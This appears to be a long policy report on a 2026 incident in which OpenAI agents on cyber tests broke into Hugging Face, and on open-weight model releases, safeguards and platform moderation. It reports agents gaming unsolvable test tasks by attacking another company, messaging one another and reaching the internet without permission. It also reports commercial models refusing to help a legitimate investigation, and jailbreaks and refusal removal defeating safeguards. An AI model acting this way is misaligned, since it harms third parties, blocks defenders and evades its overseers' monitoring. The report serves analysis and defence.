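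The refusals obstructed the investigation after Hugging Face's own monitoring had detected the break-in. The company does not report that they delayed the detection. A slow investigation can still do harm, because until a company knows which credentials an intruder has taken, it doesn't know which to replace first, and the intruder may still be using them.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) held an online meeting about the incident on July 23, attended by nearly 700 security chiefs. It reports that a recurring theme was "guardrail asymmetry", in which safeguards restrict a defender who follows the rules while an attacker finds a model without safeguards. The discussion doesn't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the problem was not unique to Hugging Face.

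### Why the text doesn't reveal who is asking

The bakery's tester and a cheat could ask an AI model the same question about the order form. After a break-in, the owner might copy the suspicious orders from her log and ask what they did, and a thief who wants to try them on another bakery could ask the same thing. The owner has a right to investigate because the shop is hers, but nothing in the orders shows that.

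A filter that reads only the content of a request can't see authorisation. Probability theory makes the limit precise. After reading a text, the filter should estimate the odds that its sender is an attacker as follows:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | attacker) / P(text | defender)

The last fraction compares how likely an attacker and a defender are to send that text. If they are equally likely, the fraction equals 1 and the text doesn't help tell them apart. In that case, if one in a hundred people who submit attack logs is an attacker, the filter can allow all hundred requests or refuse them all, but even a better classifier couldn't identify the attacker from the text.

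Real requests usually contain clues that they are genuine. An investigator may submit thousands of log lines from one company's servers, with times and machine names, which a thief would seldom have. But attackers can invent such details once they learn that these make a model more helpful, and they can also claim to be investigators. The Reuters report *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, published by teiss, notes that attackers in recent break-ins had persuaded models that they were doing legitimate defensive work. AI companies are therefore wary of relaxing their filters.

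### Vetting, a model in reserve and looser filters

In a trusted-access scheme, a provider checks its users before an emergency, which gives it information that the text of a request lacks. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme only after the intrusion. A company that applies while intruders are in its network may get approval too late, because the agents in this intrusion went from one server to several clusters in less than 13 hours on a weekend.

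A victim with advance approval still has to send its logs, and any credentials in them, to another company. An intruder who has taken over staff accounts might also be able to use the victim's approved access, although hardware keys make this harder. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models to investigate the July intrusion, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose models had attacked it, before either company knew of the connection.

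Keeping an open-weight model ready in-house avoids all of these problems. The Cloud Security Alliance compares this to keeping specialists on retainer, where companies pay them in advance to be available in an emergency. It recommends that companies test beforehand whether the model can analyse malicious code and rehearse what to do if a model refuses.

Hardware is the obstacle for many organisations. Towards AI's *TAI #210* reports that a practical installation of GLM-5.2 needs eight Nvidia H200 chips or similar. Hugging Face had suitable machines and staff who could use them. A hospital or a town council probably has neither, and would have to rely on a smaller model or rent computers at short notice. The reserve model should also run on machines separate from the rest of the network, so that an intruder can't disable it or read the investigators' work.

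Providers could instead filter requests for analysis less strictly than requests for help with an attack. A model would then explain malicious code but refuse to write or improve it. Hugging Face needed a timeline and a list of stolen credentials, neither of which required a new exploit, so such a rule might have let its requests through. OpenAI already makes a similar distinction for approved defenders in its Blue tier.

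This approach has a weakness when applied to the general public, because attackers need explanations too. Someone who has copied another person's attack code must understand it before adapting it, and a clear account of why it failed on one system may be most of what they need to make it work on another. A looser filter for analysis is still worth trying when a request is mainly about what has already happened, because the answer is more useful to the victim than to anyone else. Companies that can afford to should avoid depending on the filters at all. Gadi Evron, who led the Cloud Security Alliance's review, advises them to secure access to both commercial and open-weight models.

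### How much was foreseeable

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that the models' ability to carry out such an attack should not have surprised anyone, although the details would have been hard to predict. The attack required at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. But GPT-5.6 Sol had already found new flaws in widely used software during Irregular's tests and had consistently taken over a simulated company network in AISI's tests. AISI had also described a model that tried to get into the testing system after it was mistakenly given an impossible task.

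That earlier case now looks like the better warning, because impossible tasks also led to the July incident. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another while attacking Hugging Face.

OpenAI had seen more evidence than the public evidence Epoch AI was judging from. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing something similar, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, two days before the first actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction. The leaders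 responsible for incident response had not understood what the messages meant.

OpenAI also had a tool that might have prevented the break-in: automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning, which it used in much of its other work but not in these tests. It now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Delangue's criticism holds either way, as he says in Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that he is not really sure why any leading laboratory wouldn't monitor such models constantly.

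### A case for open models or for safeguards

Delangue and the AI researcher Andrew Ng see the incident as evidence that defenders need open models. In the statement published with OpenAI's announcement, Delangue said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. On social media, he also asked for more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones".

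Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, points out that the incident reversed the account some laboratories had given, in which open models were the danger and their own guarded models were the protection. A closed model carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and an open model provided the help. Ng accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but would put more effort into making people use them responsibly and less into making the models safe.

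The facts support part of this argument. An open-weight model was useful to a defender when the commercial services were not, and it kept sensitive data inside the company. The incident also shows that keeping a model's weights closed does not guarantee that its developer controls what it does. It gives less support to the case for giving everyone unrestricted models. A closed model might have done the same analysis if Hugging Face had been given suitable access. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, also wrote in its first disclosure that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

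Others think the debate about open models misses the most important issue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges that GLM-5.2's part in the investigation could be presented as a success for AI in cybersecurity, but considers the incident above all a case of misaligned AI, in which a model pursued its goal in a way its developer did not want, by breaking into another company to cheat on a test.

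Ng's comparison is also weakened because the closed models that refused to help had their safeguards on, while the models that attacked had many of theirs switched off. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym, and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out such system-level safeguards. So although safeguards got in a defender's way, the incident also gives a reason to want them on any model capable of such an attack.

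In July, Hugging Face could benefit from an open model without much of this risk. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the attack, but Epoch AI judged that open-weight models did not yet match the cyber capability that the attacking models had shown. This gap may not last, since OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability soon, and the more capable GLM-5.3 followed in August.

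## Deciding whether and how to release model weights

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can use what it learns afterwards only in its next model. If it sells access to the model instead, it can correct a mistake for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it added protections to Astra.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that has published a model's weights can't cut off an attacker who uses the model, and may never learn of the attack. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard even to track where an open-weight model has spread and how people use it. One release therefore gives a developer little evidence about whether the next would be safe.

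Researchers are working on ways to recover some of this knowledge. A developer can hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights, and statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another. If investigators seized an attacker's computer, they might be able to use either method to identify the model on it, but only after the attack.

Copies also spread fast. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 25, 2026. By September 2, users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face 94,403 times and a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, 441,348 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The number of people using the models could be lower or higher, since one person may download a model repeatedly and one copy can serve a whole company.

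Because a release is permanent, waiting can be better than publishing at once, even when publishing at once would do more good than harm on average. Suppose a release has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Publishing immediately yields an average benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units. If the developer can find out which case it is in by waiting, and the delay loses 1 unit of benefit either way, it would publish only in the good case, and the average would rise to 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 units.

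If the developer would publish the weights regardless of what it found, the delay adds nothing and the average falls to 3. A delay is useful when the findings could change whether or how the developer releases the weights, or when defenders use the time to prepare.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed that some users would try to make its open-weight gpt-oss models more dangerous, so before releasing them it did this itself, under controlled conditions, and measured how capable the result was. It concluded that even the modified version fell short of its High threshold, and released the weights in August 2025.

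Testing the most dangerous version of a model that a user could make is a better basis for a release decision than counting refusals, because the result doesn't depend on safeguards staying in place after download. If that version is tolerable, it matters much less who removes the refusals. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. They warn that without common tests of this kind, developers have a reason to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

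A worst-case test can go out of date within months. From June 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. By August, Z.ai had turned the same base model into GLM-5.3 through additional training alone, and GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2. For a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June to still hold in August, the testers would have had to anticipate that improvement.

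Few attackers could have done the work behind GLM-5.3's cybersecurity gains. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it used AI agents to build some of them. A criminal gang would struggle to do this, but a government's hackers might manage it.

Open-weight models have also become much more capable since gpt-oss came out. On AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. That rating was a precaution, so the similar performance doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 is High. But a developer that applied OpenAI's 2025 reasoning to today's best open-weight models could no longer expect to find them below High. If a model was High, most of the safeguards that OpenAI relies on at that level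 would not work on downloaded copies.

### GLM-5.3: eleven days between launch and weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The company explained that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks" and that selected security partners would evaluate it first in controlled settings (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai planned to complete its security assessments and strengthen its safeguards during the delay. Only verified users in a trusted access programme would get the most sensitive cyber functions.

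Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Wagner took this as a sign that the management of open-weight risk in China was becoming more sophisticated. The public explanation was a real step, although Wagner is not a neutral observer, because Concordia AI co-wrote a risk management framework with Z.ai.

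Z.ai had already tested the model with outside experts. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses the company's former name, lists researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams, among them Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. The article describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, whereas Axios reports that Z.ai considers more than 1,000 critical or high. The trials showed that the model was good at finding flaws, but not whether its safeguards would stop an attacker from using it to do the same.

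Reports differ on who could use GLM-5.3 while the weights were unavailable. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* describes a limited release to trusted partners, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model as available to subscribers from $18 a month, with the weights still to come. Z.ai may have widened access within days, or subscribers may have received a version without the sensitive functions. If the public could use the model, Z.ai had a chance to see how people misused it before giving up control, one of the main benefits of a staged release.

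Organisations applied to the partner programme through an online form. Someone later rebuilt the form on Hugging Face, as *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, to show that a gated repository could handle applications.

### What governed the release

Z.ai gave a date for the release, but the accounts of the launch mention no level of hacking ability above which the company would withhold the weights, and no share of attacks that the safeguards had to withstand. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had both a measurement and a threshold, although OpenAI chose the threshold itself.

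Z.ai released the weights three days early. When noze examined the release on September 2, it found the text of the licence and detailed notes on how Z.ai had run its benchmarks, both of which had been missing from the August announcement. The notes are useful for checking the company's scores, but they don't cover what the partners found during the delay or what Z.ai changed in response.

Z.ai may have made important changes without describing them. But it set the release date before the assessments were complete and then published early, which suggests that it expected to publish almost regardless of what the partners reported. In that case, the only benefit of the delay was whatever the partners could repair and Z.ai could improve in eleven days.

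Like Z.ai, Moonshot AI allowed eleven days between launching its model, Kimi K3, and its deadline for publishing the weights. Z.ai described the interval as a safety measure, while for Moonshot it was only the release schedule. Four days before Moonshot's deadline, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 had completed The Last Ones and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. Their assessment does not mention any change to the release date.

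Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai tried to use the interval. It gave defenders early access and started Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers access to the model. It also offered a service that scans code for flaws.

Much of this help didn't depend on publishing the weights. Z.ai can audit a project or scan its code with a model that stays on Z.ai's own servers. Publishing the weights has other benefits, such as letting a company analyse an attack without sending its logs to anyone, as Hugging Face did in July, and letting other providers compete on price. Z.ai also argued that a few closed-model companies should not control advanced defensive tools, and offering the model only through its own service would have made Z.ai another such company.

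Trusted access did little to restrict the sensitive functions after August 25. Z.ai could still withhold them on its own service, but independent tests showed that the downloaded model could build working exploits and carry out multi-stage attacks. The company acknowledged in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model.

### The licence

Only the smaller Flash version of GLM-5.3 has a plain MIT licence, although the full model is sometimes described as having one too. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material with almost no conditions. According to noze, the full model's licence copies that text nearly word for word and adds one restriction.

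The restriction applies to companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only build the model into a finished product or pass requests to another host are exempt.

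Reviewing the largest cloud companies could do some good, since they serve many customers and can monitor them. But these companies already have security departments and reputations to protect. An attacker is more likely to run the model privately or use a small host that does little vetting, and the clause does not cover small hosts. The restriction therefore targets the wrong companies for preventing cyber misuse. It may be more useful to Z.ai for bargaining with large competitors that want to sell its model.

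Licence terms generally deter organisations that have something to lose from a lawsuit, but not someone who is prepared to break into a hospital's network.

### How well the safeguards held

Evaluators have used several methods to test the safeguards of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Most tested the models' published or standard versions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also reports results from SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

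| Model | Evaluator | What the evaluator tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Exploit building and an attack on a simulated network | Safeguards prevented neither |
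| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 multi-stage attacks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Simple techniques for getting past the safeguards | Worked 64% to 100% of the time |

The two CAISI results seem to conflict because GLM-5.2 apparently responded much more to the user's stated purpose than to the task itself. CAISI wrote the 30 requests so that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because so many cyber tasks are dual-use. The ten exploit-building tasks came from ExploitBench and contained no such statement. The model would therefore help a malicious user who asked for a working exploit without giving a purpose, though it would refuse one who stated a malicious plan.

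GLM-5.2's refusals were reasonably hard to bypass where they did apply. CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and used the result from the most effective one for each model. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

Anthropic's result for GLM-5.3 was much worse than CAISI's. Fasano and colleagues also tried the same techniques on Claude models with their safeguards on, and none succeeded. The difference between Anthropic's and CAISI's results probably comes from the tests, which used different tasks and different ways of getting round refusals, since Z.ai's safeguards are unlikely to have become weaker after a period meant for strengthening them. Neither organisation compared GLM-5.3 before and after the eleven days, so the results show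 that the safeguards were still poor but not how much Z.ai had improved them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but Irregular's result is consistent with it. Irregular tested the weights that Z.ai officially released, and Pogorelec reports that the model complied with all 13 attacks.

A high refusal rate isn't always desirable. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on it, and a company's security tester might have had the same trouble. A developer that keeps its weights private can partly solve this by giving approved defenders a less restricted version, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one set of refusals for everyone. Strict refusals most hinder honest users who lack the skill to modify the model.

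Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware can also bypass the refusals entirely, as NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, points out. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound, since they measure how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. The tests are still useful for assessing casual misuse and companies that offer the model to customers without adding their own protections. They are of little use for assessing the risk from a skilled attacker, for whom the model's ability matters far more than its tendency to refuse.

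### Leaving out dangerous training data

Filtering the training data would avoid the problem of removable safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe a method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also threw out many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science. It has worked less well on narrow topics, and one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective.

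Even when filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, the model can still use that knowledge if someone supplies it in a prompt. In one experiment, a model that knew nothing about biological threats could answer questions about them when given a text containing the answers. An attacker could similarly give a filtered model published descriptions of software flaws. This would probably help less with building exploits, which takes practice as well as facts, but researchers have not properly compared filtered and unfiltered models when both can look things up.

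Much of GLM-5.3's hacking skill came from practice late in training, so Z.ai could have published a version without that practice and kept the full version on its own servers. Defenders would have lost some of the model's skill at finding flaws, but anyone who needed it could have applied for access to the full version.

It is hard to decide which training exercises to leave out of a version whose weights will be published. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai tried to improve the model's ability to find flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew more than the company had intended. Training on ordinary programming exercises may have a similar but smaller effect. A developer would therefore have to test the published version for hacking ability even if it had removed every exercise labelled as cyber.

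Researchers are also trying to make safeguards harder to remove. These defences have tended to do much better in their designers' tests than in tests by outsiders, and the strongest ones often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether any such method can meaningfully hinder misuse.

### Smaller models and partial releases

A developer can publish a small model and keep its best one closed. The small model will usually be less capable, but more people can run it. GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion weights, and the full model has 753 billion. At one byte per weight, the Flash model would fit on three Nvidia H200 chips, while the full model would need six.

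Flash also shows that developers don't always take more care with the version that will spread most widely. It had nearly five times as many downloads as the full model by September 2, and its licence lacks even the clause about large hosts. Flash had become popular on public services under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai acknowledged it, so its users didn't know whose model they were trying. Small size alone is a poor reason to skip a worst-case test, especially as small models keep getting better.

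Other proposals would give users part of a model. In a split deployment, the user's computer does some of the calculation and the developer's servers do the rest, so the developer can still cut off a user who attacks someone. The two sides must exchange data for each token the model generates, which slows it down. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and researchers don't yet know how much a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

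A developer could instead make the model run only on particular secure chips, or publish it in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's cooperation. Existing encryption methods of this kind can handle at most tens of millions of weights, so GLM-5.3 is thousands of times too large. The chips would be expensive and might exclude the small teams that open-weight models are supposed to help. Casper and colleagues regard all of these as possible steps toward a full release, but none yet looks practical for a leading model.

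As an easier intermediate stage, a developer can already let selected customers fine-tune the model on its own servers and watch what they try to do with it. To learn about misuse, the developer would have to permit some training it would normally block, so this stage needs close supervision.

### Holding the weights until the patches are in

A longer delay linked to repairs seems the most promising option for cyber. Z.ai and its partners had found 2,436 flaws by the time of the announcement. Fixing all of them before the weights came out would have taken more than 220 repairs a day. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw.

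Z.ai could have tied the release to progress on its own list of flaws, for example by publishing the weights once maintainers had fixed nearly all of the critical ones and most users had installed the fixes. This would have given the delay a purpose that outsiders could check. It would also have addressed the danger that an attacker could download GLM-5.3 and use it to find the same flaws while they were still exploitable.

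Such a rule would not cover flaws the partners had missed. The developer could estimate how many remained by running the model again on the repaired software and measuring how often it found serious flaws. If that rate had not fallen, releasing the weights would be as dangerous as it was before the patches.

The delay would also need a limit. Some equipment, such as certain factory controllers, never gets patched, so a developer that waited for every system to be fixed would never release the weights. Companies that want to run the model in-house would also have to wait, unless the developer gave them copies early and accepted the risk of a leak.

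If another developer publishes an equally capable model partway through a three-month delay, waiting out the rest protects almost nobody. That is a reason to review the delay when a comparable model appears, but not to skip it, because the repairs made before then would still have been useful. Z.ai was well placed to wait because in August it believed that it had the strongest open-weight model for finding flaws, and CAISI's assessment in September supported that belief.

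## What hosting platforms check, restrict and remove

A file on a hosting platform may contain malicious code that attacks the computer of whoever opens it, or it may be safe to open but contain a model that helps its user attack someone else. Hugging Face scans every upload for malicious code, but its documentation describes no similar check for whether a model could help someone attack others. To address that risk, the company relies on a content policy, reports from users, and conditions that uploaders set for their own files.

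### Scanning files for malicious code

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for viruses each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Each file then gets a badge marking it clean or infected. A missing badge may mean the scan is still running or has failed. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning and the company advises the owner to delete it. The documentation does not mention automatic removal.

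A file of model weights can carry a virus, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Many developers save weights as pickle files, which can contain instructions that a computer carries out when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that attackers can use such a file to run code on the user's machine. Hugging Face lists the outside software that each pickle file calls on, so that users can look for anything suspicious. It also promotes a safer format called Safetensors. It still accepts pickle files so that people can use the tools they choose, though it says this burdens its engineering and security teams.

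Other companies' scanners add to these checks. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes one from the security company JFrog, which examines what the code inside a model file would do, because such code isn't always malicious. The malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) has also connected its analysis to the platform.

Scanners can miss malicious code, so a model with a clean badge may still be unsafe. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found malicious code in two models that the platform had not marked as unsafe. The virus scanner and a scanner from the company Protect AI found no problem, and Hugging Face's own pickle scanner apparently didn't recognise the file type. The model the researchers examined looked like a trial of a new method, not part of a real attack.

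The software that loads a model can also have flaws. In September 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned that a Hugging Face library could save code from a model's repository on a user's computer even if the user declined to trust that code. No official fix existed when the warning came out.

All these checks protect the person who downloads the file. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks could pass them all, because its skill is spread across billions of ordinary numbers and the file contains no malicious program. If the bakery's tester downloaded such a model, she could take a clean badge as a sign that her laptop was safe, but she couldn't learn from it what a thief could do with the same file.

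### Testing what a model can do

Hugging Face's documentation on malware scanning, moderation and gated models does not describe any test of a model's hacking ability before publication, and neither do GitHub's rules on malware and exploits. A platform could run such tests privately, but uploaders and the public would not know which models it tested or what score would keep a model off the site.

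Testing every upload would be very expensive. Japan's AI Safety Institute spent $679 and about 74 hours running GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. At that price, testing all 3 million models on Hugging Face would cost about $2 billion. Most of the money would be wasted on models that can't write exploits, such as those that identify birds in photographs.

A platform could learn most of what it needs from far fewer tests. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it new skills, so one test of GLM-5.3 reveals much about every copy of it. AISI and CAISI already publish results for some leading open-weight models, and they tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out. The platform would mainly need to know which models descend from which. Uploaders often state this on the model card, and the statistical tests that researchers are developing could help when they don't.

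The original model's score would still be only a rough guide to the models derived from it. A platform that judged GLM-5.3 by GLM-5.2's score would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3, even though the two share a base model.

Hugging Face could also make uploaders responsible for assessing their models, as it already does for two other kinds of harm. Its content policy, as archived by the independent service ConductAtlas, requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading to minimise the risk that someone could use their content to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. This duty depends on what a model could produce, regardless of the uploader's intent. The clause does not mention cyberattacks.

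### Hugging Face's policy on cyber harm

Hugging Face's main rules on cyber harm appear in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. They prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", such as viruses.

The ban on content designed for attacks depends on the content's purpose. The ban on generating malicious code is harder to apply to a model, because a model doesn't attempt anything until somebody gives it a task. This rule more plausibly covers models that someone made or adapted for writing malware than every model that could write malicious code on request. The broader reading would exclude most good programming models, and Hugging Face clearly doesn't follow it, because it hosts GLM-5.3.

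The same part of the policy covers spam, cryptocurrency mining and buying "likes", which suggests its drafters mainly had in mind people who misuse the platform or upload viruses. The policy is dated April 10, 2025, a year before Mythos Preview showed how well a model could build exploits.

A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories in response to new challenges from machine learning. The company could therefore restrict a dangerous model without first rewriting the policy.

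The clause names consent as a core value in these decisions. Consent is a natural test for sexual images of real people. It also matters in hacking, because the bakery's owner has agreed to the tester's attack but not to the cheat's. But the platform can't check for consent when someone uploads a model, because the model's future users have not yet chosen their targets.

### Reports and removals

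Anyone who thinks a model breaks the rules can report its repository. Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists the possible reasons as an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else. The person reporting adds a description, and the report opens a public discussion.

Public reports let the uploader respond and others judge whether the complaint is fair. They are less suitable for a dangerous model, because explaining the danger publicly also advertises the model to anyone looking for one. Hugging Face sends complaints about individual comments to its moderation team instead.

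After reviewing a report, the company can choose from several responses, which ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* reproduces:

- ask the uploader to change the content
- take it out of the rankings
- label it as not for all audiences
- restrict interactions with it
- disable or remove it
- suspend or close the account

Some of these responses would do little about a hacking model. An audience label that may spare people an unpleasant picture won't discourage someone who wants to break into a hospital's network. Removing the model from the rankings might at least reduce the number of people who find it by chance.

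Clear violations of the policy are "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The clause doesn't specify what action. Uploaders can contest a decision by email or through a certified dispute body, but the policy sets no deadline for the company to respond.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced a well-known dispute over a harmful model in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes videos about the field, had trained a language model, GPT-4chan, on posts from a notoriously racist board of the forum 4chan. He used bots to post thousands of the model's messages on the board without telling the other users, and published the weights on Hugging Face.

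The company at first left the model available but switched off the tool for trying it in a browser, then later blocked downloads as well. Delangue, the chief executive, objected particularly to the experiment with the bots. Copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* later listed three things the company would pay attention to: where a model or dataset came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. Each gave the company a reason to worry about GPT-4chan. The decision was easier because Kilcher had also shown the misuse in public.

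A hacking model rarely comes with such evidence. When it is released, nobody has used it yet, and Hugging Face can't observe what people later do with their copies. The company would have to judge the model mainly by its origin and the uploader's description.

### Who controls a gated repository

Uploaders on Hugging Face can require people to request access before downloading a model. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* explains that the uploader turns on this requirement, sets the conditions and decides which requests to approve. Hugging Face provides the request form and enforces the uploader's decisions. The page describes no role for Hugging Face staff in approving applicants.

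By default, anyone who requests access to a gated model gets the files immediately after logging in and agreeing to share their username and email address. Uploaders who want to decide who gets access must switch to manual approval.

The uploader can also ask for an applicant's employer, country or intended use, but the documentation does not mention any check of the answers by Hugging Face. An optional block on users in the European Union relies on IP addresses, which do not always show where a person is.

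This is much weaker than the identity checks and monitoring in OpenAI's Daybreak scheme. On Hugging Face, the uploader can withdraw someone's access at any time, which prevents further downloads but doesn't remove any copy that person already has.

A developer can add a stricter screening process before granting access to a gated model on Hugging Face. When Meta first released Llama 2, applicants had to request access on Meta's own website. A developer could check identities on a site like this and use a program to send its decisions to Hugging Face.

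Checking people individually would take a lot of work for a popular model. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 94,403 times in its first eight days. If each download had come from a different applicant and each check had taken five minutes, Z.ai would have needed more than 120 full-time reviewers to keep up. There would probably have been fewer applicants than downloads, but manual approval still suits a short trial with selected partners better than a general release.

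Gating a model may be more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one. The uploader can export a list of applicants with their names, email addresses and request times, which could give investigators initial leads, although a false name and a disposable address would be of little use.

The uploader controls the gate, so conditions on the original model don't restrict access to its copies. Someone who downloads a gated model, removes its refusals and uploads the result can choose a gate that approves requests automatically, or no gate.

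### The dispute over modified models

On November 11, 2026, the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting thousands of models with their safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July, based on tags that indicate such changes. Many were still on the platform in November.

The total doesn't show how many of these models could help with a serious attack. The counted models make up about 0.2% of those on the platform, and some may be too weak to build an exploit. People also want models without refusals for other reasons, such as writing violent fiction. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses any modified model whose uploader didn't use the relevant ones.

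In early October, Hugging Face took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. The same uploader still offered several other models advertised as unrestricted, including another modified copy of GLM-5.3 in a gated repository. The uploader claimed that this copy refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Other accounts presented their models as tools for attack. One described its version of GLM-5.3 as made for offensive security and claimed that the model had produced working ransomware in tests. Uploaders have a reason to exaggerate, because such claims attract downloads. But Hugging Face's policy depends on what the content is designed for, and this uploader had stated the purpose openly.

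Hugging Face did not respond when Transformer asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others. It may act only on reports it receives. Its policy describes action "after receiving and reviewing a report", so a model that nobody reports could stay up indefinitely. This could explain the uneven treatment before November 11, but it would be a poor reason to leave the remaining models up after that date, because Stokel-Walker had publicly identified several of them.

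Hugging Face had responded unevenly to press questions before. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models for making sexual images of real people without their consent. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to the models, the company removed some but not all of them. It published no reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it judged the remaining models acceptable or had not finished reviewing them.

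People who work on these models disagree about whether they belong on the platform. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the change merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn".

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks that freely distributing models with their safeguards removed creates obvious risks. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone.

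Weidmann is right that removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself show an intention to attack anyone. In July, Hugging Face staff needed a model that would read attack logs without refusing, and others could use a modified model for the same purpose. This argument doesn't apply to a page that promotes its model for making ransomware.

### Five uploads under the same policy

The policy gives uneven results because its wording is based on an upload's purpose, while the danger depends largely on what the upload can do. The table applies the policy's two prohibitions on cyber harm to five possible uploads.

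| Upload | What it could contribute to an attack | Result under the policy's wording |
|---|---|---|
| An unmodified model with high cyber scores | A great deal | Allowed |
| A copy with its refusals removed and no stated use | The same skill, with fewer obstacles | Probably allowed |
| The same copy, labelled for attacks | Exactly as much as the unlabelled copy | Prohibited |
| A gated model for authorised security tests | Depends on the model | Unclear |
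| A dataset of working exploits | Ready-made attacks and training material | Prohibited if read literally |

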